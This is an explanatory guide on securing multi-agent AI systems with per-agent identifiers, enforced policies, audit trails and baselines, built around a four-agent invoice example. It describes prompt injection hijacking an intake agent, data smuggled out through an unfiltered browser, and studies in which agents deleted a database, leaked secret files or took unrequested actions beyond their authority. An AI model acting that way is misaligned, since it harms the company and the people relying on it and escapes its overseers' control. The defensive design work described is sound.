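# Separate policies, audit trails and behavioural baselines for AI agents that work together

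## What is kept separate for each agent, and why

An AI agent is a language model running in a software loop that lets it plan a step, act through tools such as email or a database, observe what happened and continue. A program that sends a document to a language model once and files the answer is not an agent, because the model does not determine what happens next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, makes the same distinction.

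Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they exchange messages, delegate work to one another or act on the same resources. If one agent writes to a folder and another reads from it, the second agent's behaviour depends on the first, even if they never exchange messages. Every agent has a principal, the person or organisation that authorises it to act and is accountable for what it does.

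Security specialists commonly advise organisations with several agents to give each one its own identifier, policy, audit trail and record of normal behaviour.

### An invoice system with four agents

Consider a company that pays its suppliers through four agents, all of which use one invoice database.

| Agent | What it does | What it has no reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Assigns work to the other agents | Write to suppliers, approve invoices, prepare transfers |
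| Intake | Reads supplier email, replies to it, writes invoice records | Approve invoices, prepare transfers |
| Matching | Compares invoices with purchase orders and approves them | Write to suppliers, prepare transfers |
| Payments | Prepares transfers of up to 5,000 euros | Write to suppliers, approve invoices |

The company is the principal of all four agents. The split between Matching and Payments follows an old rule in human accounts departments that nobody should both start and approve the same payment.

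Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups in mid-2026 and had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. They did find coding tools that start worker agents in parallel, and office assistants, each serving a different employee, that can encounter each other in shared documents and calendars. So a company can end up with a multi-agent system without planning to build one.

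### The identifier and what depends on it

The Payments agent's identifier is a unique name, backed by a cryptographic key that no other agent holds. Its policy is a set of machine-checked rules on which actions it may take, on what and under which conditions. It may prepare transfers of up to 5,000 euros against approved invoices, and little else. Software outside the agent, called the enforcement point, checks each attempted action against those rules and allows or blocks it. The agent's audit trail is a time-ordered record, which other people can check, of what it received, did and passed on. Its behavioural baseline is a statistical description of its normal activity, perhaps 25 transfers on a working day, nearly all to suppliers it has paid before. Monitoring software compares new activity with that baseline and produces a risk score, which measures how far the agent has recently departed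 from its normal behaviour or pushed the limits of its policy.

The policy, the trail and the baseline are each looked up or filed under the agent's identifier, so a wrong identifier causes errors in all three. When a request to prepare a transfer arrives, the enforcement point must identify the agent that sent it before it can pick the right rules. The logging software uses the same identifier to record the actor, and the monitoring software uses it to choose the right history for comparison.

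An agent cannot simply state its own name, because it could then in effect choose whose permissions it uses. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes this happening when an agent framework forwards the caller's identity as a line of text in the message and the enforcement point reads that line. The paper proposes taking the identity from the connection itself, where the agent has to prove that it holds a short-lived credential. It adds that a proven identity with no policy attached is only a label. Oswal and Cadeddu both work for Aurite AI, which builds a control system of this kind, and the paper argues for a design but reports no measured outcomes. The argument still seems sound, because it rests on what a policy lookup needs and hardly at all on Aurite's product.

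*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, rules out recognising each agent by its behaviour instead of its name, because the same prompt may lead an agent to materially different actions on successive runs. This variability is also a concern for behavioural baselines, but a baseline requires less consistency than identification does. It can tolerate considerable differences between runs as long as the spread of the agent's activity over many runs stays fairly stable.

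In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell developers to construct each agent as "a distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. They use "principal" in an older security sense to mean whatever holds the permissions, which can be the agent itself. Reid and colleagues add that each identifier should lead to a named human owner who is accountable for the agent's configuration and behaviour.

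### Four agents behind one account

The quick alternative is for all four agents to share one service account, a set of credentials meant for software. Setting it up takes an afternoon and everything works, but sharing the account becomes a problem when something goes wrong.

Suppose a transfer of 4,800 euros goes to a bank account that does not belong to the supplier. The log shows that the service account changed the supplier's bank details at 10:02, approved the invoice at 10:05 and prepared the transfer at 10:06. The log names only the service account, so an investigator cannot tell from it whether Intake changed the details after reading a fraudulent email or Payments changed them itself. Changing supplier records is Intake's job, but that does not show that Intake made the change, because the investigator is trying to find out whether each agent kept to its job.

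Lending the agents an employee's credentials is worse. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that nobody can then tell the agents' actions from the employee's in the logs. Reid and colleagues list shared credentials as one of three reasons an organisation may identify the agent at fault but fail to trace it to an accountable principal. The other two are that the agent serves several people and nobody records whose task it was doing, and that the identity system never linked the agent to an owner. They regard all three as control gaps that organisations could close today with mature standards.

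A shared account must also hold every permission that any of the four agents needs, or one of them will stop working, so each agent gets all of those permissions. This is dangerous for Intake because it reads text from strangers. An attacker can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email that the model then follows as if they came from its principal. With its own policy, a hijacked Intake can write a false invoice record and send misleading replies. Under the shared account, it can also approve the false invoice and prepare the payment, because no software enforces the organisation's split between approving and paying.

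The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use a hypothetical case to show the danger of excess permissions. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and modifies contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity carried out every action. The case involves one agent with too many permissions, not a shared account, but sharing an account usually gives each agent more permissions than it needs, and in the invoice system this would apply to all four agents. The same agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged for long periods, protect poorly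 or share across agents. Revoking a stolen shared key also stops every agent that uses it, so the company must either halt its payments or leave the attacker with access.

The damage to the baseline is less obvious. Suppose Intake sends 200 emails on an ordinary day and Payments sends none. If Payments sends ten one day, that is unprecedented for Payments, and somebody should look at it at once. But in the shared account's history, it is only a 5 per cent rise in emails, which a busy Monday could explain. The blended baseline of 200 emails and 25 transfers a day does not describe any agent the company has.

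Separation also has drawbacks. Oswal and Cadeddu report that in their own system, each check delays the action it guards, each running agent needs a helper program to handle its identity, and if the checking software fails, the agents can do nothing until it recovers. Separate logs can also make an investigation harder. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, planning, retrieval and execution agents, each with a limited scope, work together on a task such as approving payments, and the outcome is wrong. The fragmented logs obscure how the decision was made, and nobody can work out which component caused the error. Giving each agent its own audit trail helps only if investigators can join the trails, for instance through a trace identifier, a label attached to every step of one task.

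### Where the practice comes from

These ideas predate AI. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that security engineers still teach. The best known is least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. The paper's glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability". It also defines a "protection group" as a principal that several individuals may use, which is a form of shared account and strains these principles.

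The behavioural baseline comes from a different field, the study of computer misuse. According to the timeline in *A Historical Perspective*, a book chapter on intrusion detection, James P. Anderson argued in a 1980 technical report for a classified customer that audit records could reveal misuse. In 1985 the US Navy funded the research institute SRI to build the first prototype of an Intrusion Detection Expert System, which combined statistical methods with fixed rules. Dorothy Denning published *An Intrusion-Detection Model* in 1986, though later writers usually cite the 1987 journal version. Her model keeps a historical profile for each user. It matches each new audit record to the right profile, which requires a reliable name on every record, then updates the profile when necessary and reports anything anomalous.

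Vendors later extended the idea to servers, devices and software accounts and sold it as user and entity behaviour analytics. AI agents fit this approach imperfectly. An employee stays for years and a server runs for months, but a running copy of an agent may last for a single task, which is too short to build up a history. A company then has to decide whether the history belongs to the running copy or to the role it fills. An analyst can also list the calls a service makes by reading its code, whereas an agent chooses its actions as it runs, so new behaviour may mean an attack or an unusual invoice.

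### Who is able to act

How much of this a company can put in place depends on whose agents are involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can impose identifiers, policies and logging on all of them. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under rules that bind every member. Each organisation still controls its own agents, but it relies on the common rules to bind the others and on a mediating party or agreement to give it reason to trust them. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Distrust is the sensible default there, and an organisation has to verify or contain each interaction itself. Risks accumulate from one setting to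 the next, so a company that sends agents onto the open internet still has all the problems it had with its internal ones.

The invoice system looks like a plain case of singular governance. Renting the language model from an outside vendor would not change that, since on this account the company and vendor are jointly deploying one agent. But the intake agent replies to suppliers by email, and if a supplier uses its own agent to handle that email, the system then includes an agent the company does not govern. Reid and colleagues warn against classing a system as internal because its builders expected a human on the other side. The company can still keep separate records for its own four agents, but it cannot inspect the supplier's agent or set its policy, and any log of what that agent did belongs to somebody else.

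### Two problems that separation leaves open

Even within one organisation, four agents with separate identifiers and carefully written policies still share one invoice database. The database is a shared resource, meaning anything that more than one agent can read, change or use up. Other examples are memory, files, tools, credentials and spending limits. If a fraudulent email leads Intake to record the wrong bank details, Matching may approve the invoice and Payments may prepare the transfer, each within its own policy, because both relied on a record that Intake was allowed to write. One of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, usually called least common mechanism, also addresses this difficulty by advising designers to minimise the mechanisms that several users share and all depend on. A company can follow that advice only so far, because the four agents are meant to work on the same invoices.

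The other problem is interaction harm, which several agents produce by their combined actions even though none of them need look abnormal alone. For example, a dishonest supplier might split a bill for 12,000 euros into three invoices of 4,000. Intake records three ordinary invoices, Matching finds a plausible purchase order for each, and Payments prepares three transfers below its limit. Every risk score stays low, and the company pays 12,000 euros without the scrutiny that a transfer of that size should have received. Reid and colleagues argue that failures in such systems "do not decompose across individual agents", and that governance therefore has to cover the whole system. If they are right, a company could miss the loss even if it separated its agents perfectly.

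## Deciding what counts as one agent and giving it an identifier

A company has to decide what counts as one agent before it can keep its agents separate. "The Payments agent" may mean the underlying language model, the role the company configured, one running copy of that role, or one copy doing one task. The choice determines which questions the company can answer after something goes wrong.

### Four possible units

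| Unit | In the invoice system | What the company can tell apart | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One version of a vendor's language model | Agents on this version from agents on another | Almost nothing, since the vendor supplies the name |
| Agent role | Payments, with its model, instructions and tools | Payments from Matching | One registration per role, which somebody must keep up to date |
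| Agent instance | The second copy of Payments started on Monday | Each running copy from its twins | Automatic issuing, many more names to store, short histories |
| Single task | That copy, paying invoice 8841 for the accounts manager | Each piece of work, and whose it was | A new credential per task, from a service that must respond before work starts |

*AI Identity* points out that two deployments of the same model share one identity at the model level, even if they behave differently. If Matching and Payments both run on one vendor's model, the model's name doesn't show which agent approved an invoice and which paid it. The name and version are still worth recording, because the company needs to know which roles are affected when a vendor announces a fault in one version. The company has to trust the vendor about which version is running, because a model card, the document in which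 a developer describes a model, doesn't prove that the model in use is the one described.

It makes sense to set rules by role, since every copy of the Payments agent should obey the same ones. Reid and colleagues consider the role too coarse for tracing, however, and advise organisations to use identifiers that distinguish instances, so that investigators can tell which of several otherwise identical agents took an action.

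"Instance" has two meanings in this field. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for agent identifiers, ties an instance to a user and a context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. An instance in this sense is roughly one chat session. Engineers who run servers usually mean a running process, which can hold many sessions. If the Payments agent clears its context after every invoice, each invoice starts a new instance under the paper's definition, but the process stays the same. A company that counts processes should therefore also log a label for each task. Otherwise it may know which process followed a hidden instruction but not which invoice contained it.

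### Three copies of Payments

Suppose the company runs three copies of Payments at the end of the month to clear a backlog, and each prepares 25 transfers. It later finds that it paid invoice 8841, for 3,200 euros, twice within four seconds.

Suppose a queue hands the same invoice to two copies of a payments agent, and each copy pays it once. With instance identifiers, the log records one payment under payments:01 and the other under payments:03, so an engineer can see that two copies were involved and check the queue. If the identifier stops at the role, both entries appear under "payments". An engineer could easily conclude that one agent lost track and repeated itself, and might spend a week rewriting its instructions, which would not fix the queue.

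Suppose payments:02 followed an instruction hidden in a supplier's note and prepared transfers to a stranger's account. If the log records only the role's name, the company has to stop all three copies and review all 75 transfers. If the log records instance identifiers, the company can stop that one copy and review its 25 transfers first. It should still check the other two copies, since they may have read the same note.

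The company can identify an agent by both role and instance. Chan and colleagues build their identifier from two parts, one shared by every instance of a system and one unique to each instance. The enforcement point can use the shared part to look up the policy, and the monitoring software can use it to file the baseline. The logging software can record both parts.

### The name and the proof

The identifier payments:02 is only a name, so the company can print it in logs and show it to suppliers. It should last as long as the records that mention it. The copy proves that the name is its own with a credential, which has to stay secret and should expire quickly.

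Chan and colleagues describe three attacks on an identifier. An attacker can alter it on the way to the recipient, forge one and attribute it to a real issuer, or attach a genuine identifier to their own agent. Encrypted connections address the first attack and digital signatures the second. Addressing the third requires binding the identifier to the particular agent that presents it. Chan and colleagues warn that without such protection, investigators who rely too heavily on identifiers may accuse innocent users, and that an identifier should probably never be the only evidence.

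Many companies use an API key as the credential, a long string that a program sends with each request and that works until somebody changes it. A better choice is a short-lived credential for the workload, meaning a running piece of software. The most mature standard for these credentials is SPIFFE, and an accompanying program, SPIRE, issues them. When payments:02 starts, it requests an identity from SPIRE. SPIRE checks properties of the requesting process, such as the machine it runs on, and issues a signed document containing its name. The document soon expires, so a thief who copies it has only a short time to use it, and SPIRE automatically replaces it before then. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommends this model because two agents can authenticate each other without a permanent shared secret.

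SPIRE can verify a process only because the company controls the machines the process runs on. A supplier cannot inspect those machines and has no reason to trust the result. *AI Identity* adds that such a credential authenticates "the container and not the content", so a fraudulent email could take over Intake without invalidating its credential.

### A token that names the person and the agent

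A workload credential shows which copy of Payments is calling, but not on whose behalf. Many agents act through a person's login, which South calls impersonation. A delegated token is the alternative. It is a signed message that identifies both the person who authorised the action and the agent taking it.

OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may access your account, has an extension for this called token exchange. Say the accounts manager, Ms Mendes, signs in and starts the payment run. Payments:02 sends the company's authorisation server two things, a token that represents her and its own workload credential. The server checks both and returns a new token, which payments:02 then presents to the transfer service. Its fields might look like this:

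| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | company-auth-server | The issuer, which signed the token |
| `sub` | mendes | The person who authorised the action |
| `act` | { `sub`: payments:02 } | The agent taking the action |
| `aud` | transfer-service | The only service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | transfers:prepare | The kind of action it permits |
| `iat` | 30 November 2026, 10:00 | When the server issued it |
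| `exp` | 30 November 2026, 10:15 | When it stops working |
| `jti` | 5c19e2 | A serial number for this one token |

The `act` field lets the transfer service record that payments:02 prepared a transfer on Mendes's authority. Without it, the service would log that Mendes prepared the transfer. She is allowed to do far more in the accounts system than prepare transfers, but the `scope` field passes on only that permission. Policy has to enforce this narrowing of permissions at every handover.

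The signature prevents anyone from altering the token, but an ordinary token works for whoever holds it. For high-stakes actions such as bank transfers, South points to FAPI, a stricter security profile for OAuth that ties each token to a key held by the rightful sender.

A harder limitation is that Mendes approved a payment run and may never have seen invoice 8841. South describes a Google protocol for purchases by agents that is meant to address this with two signed records, one of the user's general instruction and one of the specific purchase. But if the user authorised the task in advance, the agent can produce the second record itself when the purchase meets the stated conditions. The record then shows only that the purchase fitted the user's instruction, which is weaker evidence than the user's approval of the purchase itself.

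### From registration to retirement

The company should register a role before the first copy runs, preferably in the identity system it already uses for employees. The entry needs the role's name and purpose, its owner, its tools, and the versions of its model and instructions. Companies commonly use a protocol called SCIM to create, change and remove staff accounts across many systems at once. South reports experimental work on extending SCIM so that an agent can have its own entry, with owners and group memberships.

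*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a scheme for governing machine identities in which an agent's owner bears "genuine accountability" and is not just a name on a form. The owner of Payments would need to understand the payment run and have the authority to stop it. An IT manager listed as the owner of 200 agents probably doesn't understand the work of each one. Owners also change jobs, so the process that closes a leaver's accounts should require the company to name a new owner for each of that person's agents.

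Copies of a registered role should get their identifiers automatically when they start, and so should sub-agents, the helpers that an agent creates while it works. If Orchestrator starts a helper to search old invoices, the helper needs its own identifier and a link to Orchestrator's. Chan and colleagues illustrate the use of such links with a hypothetical fraudster whose agent creates many sub-agents, perhaps through different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the fraudster could choose an AI company that issues no identifiers, and that the police might find the fraudster anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the identifiers may only save time. The invoice company is better placed because it controls the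 platform and can refuse to run a helper with no recorded parent. The links also help it find sub-agents still running after it has stopped their parent.

It is not settled whether an altered agent is still the same agent. Chan and colleagues would give a system a new identifier when its underlying model changes. They would also do this after fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, and would link the new identifier to the old one. They tentatively suggest that a saved session keep its identifier when it is reloaded, because earlier incidents may explain what it does next. If a session splits into two branches, each branch would get a new identifier linked to the original.

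Instructions are harder to handle. Chan and colleagues list them among the information an identifier can link to. *AI Identity* treats them as part of an agent's identity and gives a hash of the instructions, a kind of digital fingerprint, as a typical marker of that identity. Taken literally, this would mean that correcting a spelling mistake creates a new agent. A workable compromise is to keep the role's name, raise a version number whenever the model or instructions change, and record that number in every log entry. The role keeps its policy and owner, and an investigator can compare behaviour before and after the change. If the purpose or tools change so much that the owner would have to write a new policy, it is better to register a new role.

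The version number is useful only if it is correct. Chan and colleagues noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of its GPT-4 model without updating the document that described it. A company should keep the model version fixed in its settings where the vendor allows this. Otherwise, it may attribute the effects of a vendor's change to its own instructions.

South separates revocation from de-provisioning at the end of an agent's life. Revocation cancels the credentials the agent is using but leaves its registration and trust relationships, which an attacker might revive. De-provisioning removes the identity itself and requires every connected system to delete the agent from its access lists. The company should never reuse the name afterwards. If a new agent were also called "payments", it would gain any permission that a forgotten system still held for the old one, and the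 audit trail would mix the two. For the same reason, the company should keep a closed entry with the old name, owner and dates for as long as it keeps the logs.

### When the trail does not reach a person

A working identifier can still fail to show who acted. One cause is shared credentials, which seem to be common. According to figures that *AI Identity* cites from another publication, only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys and others let them use people's credentials.

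Agents that serve several people pose a harder problem. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salary data because its owner can, and it may reveal salaries to colleagues who have no right to see them. A delegated token would correctly name the officer and the agent but would not prevent this, because the answer goes to the whole group. The agent should use only the permissions that everyone in the chat shares, and South found no standard method for working those out. Tracing is easier. If the agent obtains a new token for each request, with the requester in the `sub` field, the log at least shows whose task it was doing.

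Some identifiers have never had an owner. The Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting models to outside tools, has relied on a registration method that lets any program request an identifier from a server. South objects that servers that accept requests from anyone accumulate clients with no link to a developer or organisation. Even if the logs are complete, an investigator cannot trace these unique identifiers to an accountable party. A company that runs such a server can avoid this by accepting only agents already in its register.

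### Where the standards stand in late 2026

A company can do most of this internally with existing standards. South concluded in October 2025 that OAuth works well when one organisation controls identity and the agent works while its user waits. It may fall short when agents cross between organisations, work unattended for long periods or serve several people at once. The following month, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would be effective or practical at scale.

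*AI Identity* gave a similarly mixed assessment in April 2026. It rated SPIFFE and related work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, as ready for production, but only for establishing identity. It found that OAuth handles a single handover of authority well but cannot adequately track a chain of them. An IETF draft called AIMS combines existing standards into a fuller design for agents, but its security sections were still unwritten.

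The IETF took up both questions at its San Francisco meeting in November. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a joint session of its OAuth and workload identity groups discussed how loosely OAuth has distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. This is the problem of the three Payments copies, and it was still under discussion in the standard that many companies would use to solve it. A separate session, AUDIT, dealt with delegation and traceability. Its IETF agenda lists use cases and a draft charter, and rules out presentations of proposed solutions. Work at that stage is years away from becoming a finished standard, and may never become one.

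The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing practical guidance, starting with a concept paper in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that about 650 responses arrived by email and that more respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them. In October, NIST published ten design principles in a post by Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles.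 It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide, so a company buying a system now can use the principles as questions for vendors but cannot yet ask for certified compliance.

### Identifying agents also identifies people

Flanagan's main worry is what all this reveals about the people the agents act for. Websites can already learn that someone looked at several airlines, but an agent's request might reveal that the person needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview their employer does not know about. If services can link the activities of a person's agents to one another, they can learn far more about that person than browsing history would show.

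Chan and colleagues accept much of this, although they favour identifiers. They argue that an identifier alone reveals nothing about the user, but that the times and details of an agent's activity might. The company that runs the agent may also keep a database linking identifiers to accounts, and criminals could steal that database or a government could demand it. Services might also use identifiers to rank users and turn some away unfairly.

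One reply is that a service often does not need to know who the person behind an agent is. Flanagan herself notes that a service can check that an agent is authorised to take an action without learning who authorised it. South describes cryptographic methods that would let an agent prove a single fact, such as that it may read medical data, without revealing its identity, but says that fitting them into existing standards and regulations would be a significant challenge. Chan and colleagues propose that services require identifiers only in some situations, starting with large financial transactions and contact with real people. Agents without identifiers could still use services.

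For the invoice company, the loss of privacy mostly affects its own staff. A log that names Mendes in every token also records when she works and how quickly she approves things. The company can put a code in the `sub` field and restrict who may look up the name behind it. This stops people from identifying her out of casual curiosity, but a determined employer could still do so.

Dealings with outsiders create a conflict that is harder to resolve. The company could give each supplier a different identifier for the same agent, so that suppliers could not compare records and build a profile. But Chan and colleagues claim that one benefit of identifiers is that many services can recognise the same malfunctioning agent and report it. With a different identifier for each supplier, only the company could tell that five complaints concerned one agent. That is probably acceptable for an agent that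 pays invoices, because the company has its own reasons to investigate. It would be a poor arrangement for the scam caller, because the only party able to connect the complaints might not want to.

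## Writing and enforcing a policy for each agent

An identifier lets the enforcement point find the right policy, but somebody has to write that policy first. It is best to start with the agent's tasks. The agent's owner lists them, works out which actions and data each one needs, permits those and refuses everything else. The company then routes every action through a check outside the agent and logs each decision.

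### Two short policies

For Intake and Payments, this procedure might produce five rules.

| Rule | Agent | Permitted action | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | Intake | Read email | Supplier mailbox only |
| I2 | Intake | Send email | Only as a reply, to the address that wrote in |
| I3 | Intake | Create or change invoice and supplier records | Any field except an invoice's approval status |
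| P1 | Payments | Read invoice and supplier records | Approved invoices only |
| P2 | Payments | Prepare a transfer | Matching has approved the invoice, the sum is at most 5,000 euros, and the sum and bank account match the records |

The enforcement point blocks anything the table does not list. The conditions matter as much as the actions. If I3 lacked its exception, a hijacked Intake could approve its own false invoice by editing the status field instead of using the approval tool.

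Suppose payments:02 asks to prepare a transfer of 3,200 euros for invoice 8841. The enforcement point takes the agent's identity from the connection, loads the Payments policy and looks up the invoice. Matching has approved the invoice and its details agree with the request, so P2 permits the transfer. A minute later, Intake reads an email with a hidden instruction and asks to prepare a transfer of 4,800 euros to a stranger. None of Intake's rules covers transfers, so the enforcement point refuses, even if whoever wrote the policy never foresaw such an email.

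Each decision's log entry should record the agent instance, the request, the result, the policy version and the rule that applied, or note that none did. A refusal may point to an attack, but in the first weeks it more often means the owner forgot to include a task in the policy. Many companies therefore run a new policy on test data first, in a mode that records which requests it would refuse without blocking them.

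A policy for a role still permits more than any single task requires. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system that uses the user's original request to work out the minimum tools and resources for the task, and blocks the rest. A language model proposes these limits beforehand, and fixed rules enforce them while the agent runs. For example, an agent asked to pay invoice 8841 could not pay invoice 8842. Because the limits come from the user's request, an email that the agent reads later cannot widen them. However, the model may still propose limits that are too loose or too tight.

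### Why the prompt is not enough

The company could skip the enforcement point and paste the same rules into each agent's instructions. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement because it relies on asking the model to comply. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had clearly told it to change nothing.

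*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that 5 of 14 policy layers in commercial products rely on the model to obey its prompt, including the rules files of the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor. None of the academic proposals it reviews relies on this. Ordinary users mostly get this form of enforcement, which is the weakest, because the stronger forms require a programmer or an administrator.

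In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with their enforcement tool, FORGE, which checks each action against formal rules before it takes effect. In one test, an agent had to summarise a document that contained a hidden instruction to send top-secret files to an outsider. With only a prompt against leaks, the agent sent the files in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent none in five trials under each of three configurations. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now dated model, so the result does not show how often a current model would fail. In another test, a multi-agent system that studies drug side effects accessed data from the US drug regulator without authorisation 40 times in 15 trials when only prompts restrained it, and never under FORGE.

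Agents can also overstep when nobody is attacking them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 648 simulated tasks in seven domains. Each task can be completed by a permitted route that takes some effort, but also offers tempting actions that go beyond the user's authority. In one task, a user asks for a poll to choose a meeting time. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the poll, then took three actions nobody had requested, including sending calendar invitations. The polling software's reply had contained a field recommending invitations, but no instruction to send them.

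Cao and colleagues tested 13 models in 25,207 runs. A program counted a run as drifting if any tool call matched a list of unauthorised calls, and a language model judged whether the agent had finished the task. The six models that completed at least 90 per cent of the tasks drifted in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in 3 per cent of runs but completed only 27 per cent of the tasks. Drift was usually avoidable, since 86 per cent of the tasks were completed without it in at least one run by one of eight models. Splitting the agent into a planner and an executor reduced one model's drift rate from 61 to 8 per cent, but the success rate of its drift-free runs fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

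Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents, so these rates do not estimate how agents behave in ordinary use. Their automated check passed a task only if agents drifted in at least two of eight trial runs, and people reviewed the tasks that kept failing the check. A human auditor found the permitted route workable in only 14 of the 20 tasks examined. None of those 20 tasks' instructions contained an explicit prohibition, so the study is poor evidence on whether agents obey explicit rules. It more strongly supports the view that capable agents will use whatever access they have if it looks helpful, which is a good reason to remove access they do not need. Agents most often overstepped by reading data that the task did not require, so owners should restrict what an agent can read as strictly as what it can do, as P1 does for Payments.

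### Where the check belongs

South recommends splitting the check between two pieces of software. The enforcement point intercepts the request, and the decision point compares it with the policy and returns "permit" or "deny". The security team can then change a rule in one place without modifying the invoice software. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group is developing a standard way for the two to communicate.

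The enforcement point can also handle older systems that accept only an API key, by checking the agent's own credential and then supplying the key itself. An agent that never holds the key to the transfer service cannot bypass the check.

A check protects only against actions that pass through it. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, describes an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web, while a filter inspects only its email. The agent can put sensitive data into a web address and send it out through the browser. McCann also warns that rules for actions the agent cannot take make the policy look more complete than it is. A company can find both faults by comparing the tools and credentials the agent can access with the actions its policy covers.

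The check also needs reliable facts. P2 requires Matching's approval, and the enforcement point has to look that up in the invoice record, because a hijacked Payments agent could falsely claim approval in its own message.

Palumbo and colleagues found that the policy decision itself took a median of less than a millisecond on customer-service tasks. In the test with the secret files, however, runs took 35 to 104 per cent longer with FORGE, partly because a blocked agent goes back to the model and tries again.

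### When two rules disagree

Suppose the company adds a rule, D1, that forbids paying any supplier it is in dispute with. Matching has approved invoice 8841, but the company is in dispute with the supplier. P2 permits the transfer, but D1 forbids it.

Many firewalls settle such conflicts by "first match wins", reading the rules from top to bottom and applying the first one that fits. The alternative is to let a prohibition override a permission, so the software evaluates every rule and refuses the request if any prohibition fits.

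| Order of the rules | First match wins | A prohibition overrides a permission |
|---|---|---|
| P2, then D1 | Allowed | Refused |
| D1, then P2 | Refused | Refused |

In FORGE, prohibitions override permissions. This is usually the better method for agents, because several people will edit a policy over the years and a prohibition added at the bottom still works. If no rule fits, FORGE applies a default decision, which the company should set to refuse.

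Exceptions are more awkward. If a court orders the company to pay one disputed invoice, adding a permission has no effect, and the owner has to write the exception into D1. Under first match wins, the owner could place the exception above D1. Editing D1 takes more work, but it seems worthwhile because it makes somebody read the prohibition before weakening it. Neither method helps when two agents' policies conflict over the same record.

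### Rules about order and origin

P2 in the Payments policy does not require the invoice to be unpaid, so it would allow the company to pay invoice 8841 twice. Palumbo and colleagues stress that enforcement cannot add a condition the policy's author left out. To prevent the double payment, the owner needs a rule about earlier events, which a plain list of permitted actions cannot express.

General policy languages, such as XACML and the one used by Open Policy Agent, existed before companies began to deploy agents. Researchers have since designed others for agents, including Progent, AgentSpec and Colang. An AgentSpec rule, for example, consists of a triggering event, a condition to test and a response. Software turns such rules into checks that always give the same answer for the same facts.

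FORGE uses Datalog, an established language for querying databases, in which each rule gives a conclusion followed by the conditions that establish it. Two rules for Payments might look like this:

```
Deny(a) :- PreparesTransfer(a), not HasApproval(a).
Deny(a) :- PreparesTransfer(a), AlreadyPaid(a).
```

Under the first line, the software denies action `a` if `a` prepares a transfer and no approval exists. Under the second, it denies a transfer for an invoice that the company has already paid.

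FORGE records messages, tool calls and results, and links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. A rule can follow these links back through several agents. For example, it can block an outgoing email that depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file, but allow one that depends only on the untrusted document. FORGE treats a model's output as depending on everything in the history the model received, so it will sometimes block a harmless action.

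These links miss some things that matter, such as whether an invoice has already been paid. If two copies of Payments pay the same invoice four seconds apart, neither copy influenced the other, so following the links back from one transfer will not lead to the other. The software has to get `AlreadyPaid` from the company's payment records.

*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) proposes a policy language with a similar scope. It can require that earlier steps in a workflow have been completed, prevent an agent from combining two incompatible powers, and restrict where a sensitive value may come from. The company could use it to keep approval separate from payment, or to refuse a bank account number that came from an email. Suresh and Gao report fewer successful attacks on two prompt injection benchmarks with every model they tested, and none with GPT-5.4.

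Rules of this kind can also form a behavioural contract, an idea borrowed from software engineering. The contract states what must be true before an action, what must be true afterwards and what must stay true throughout. For Payments, an approval must exist before a transfer, the record must show the transfer afterwards, and the total for the payment run must never exceed the sum the accounts manager authorised. *ActGov* includes a related feature, a record of obligations the agent has yet to meet, which could stop Payments from closing a run before reporting every transfer.

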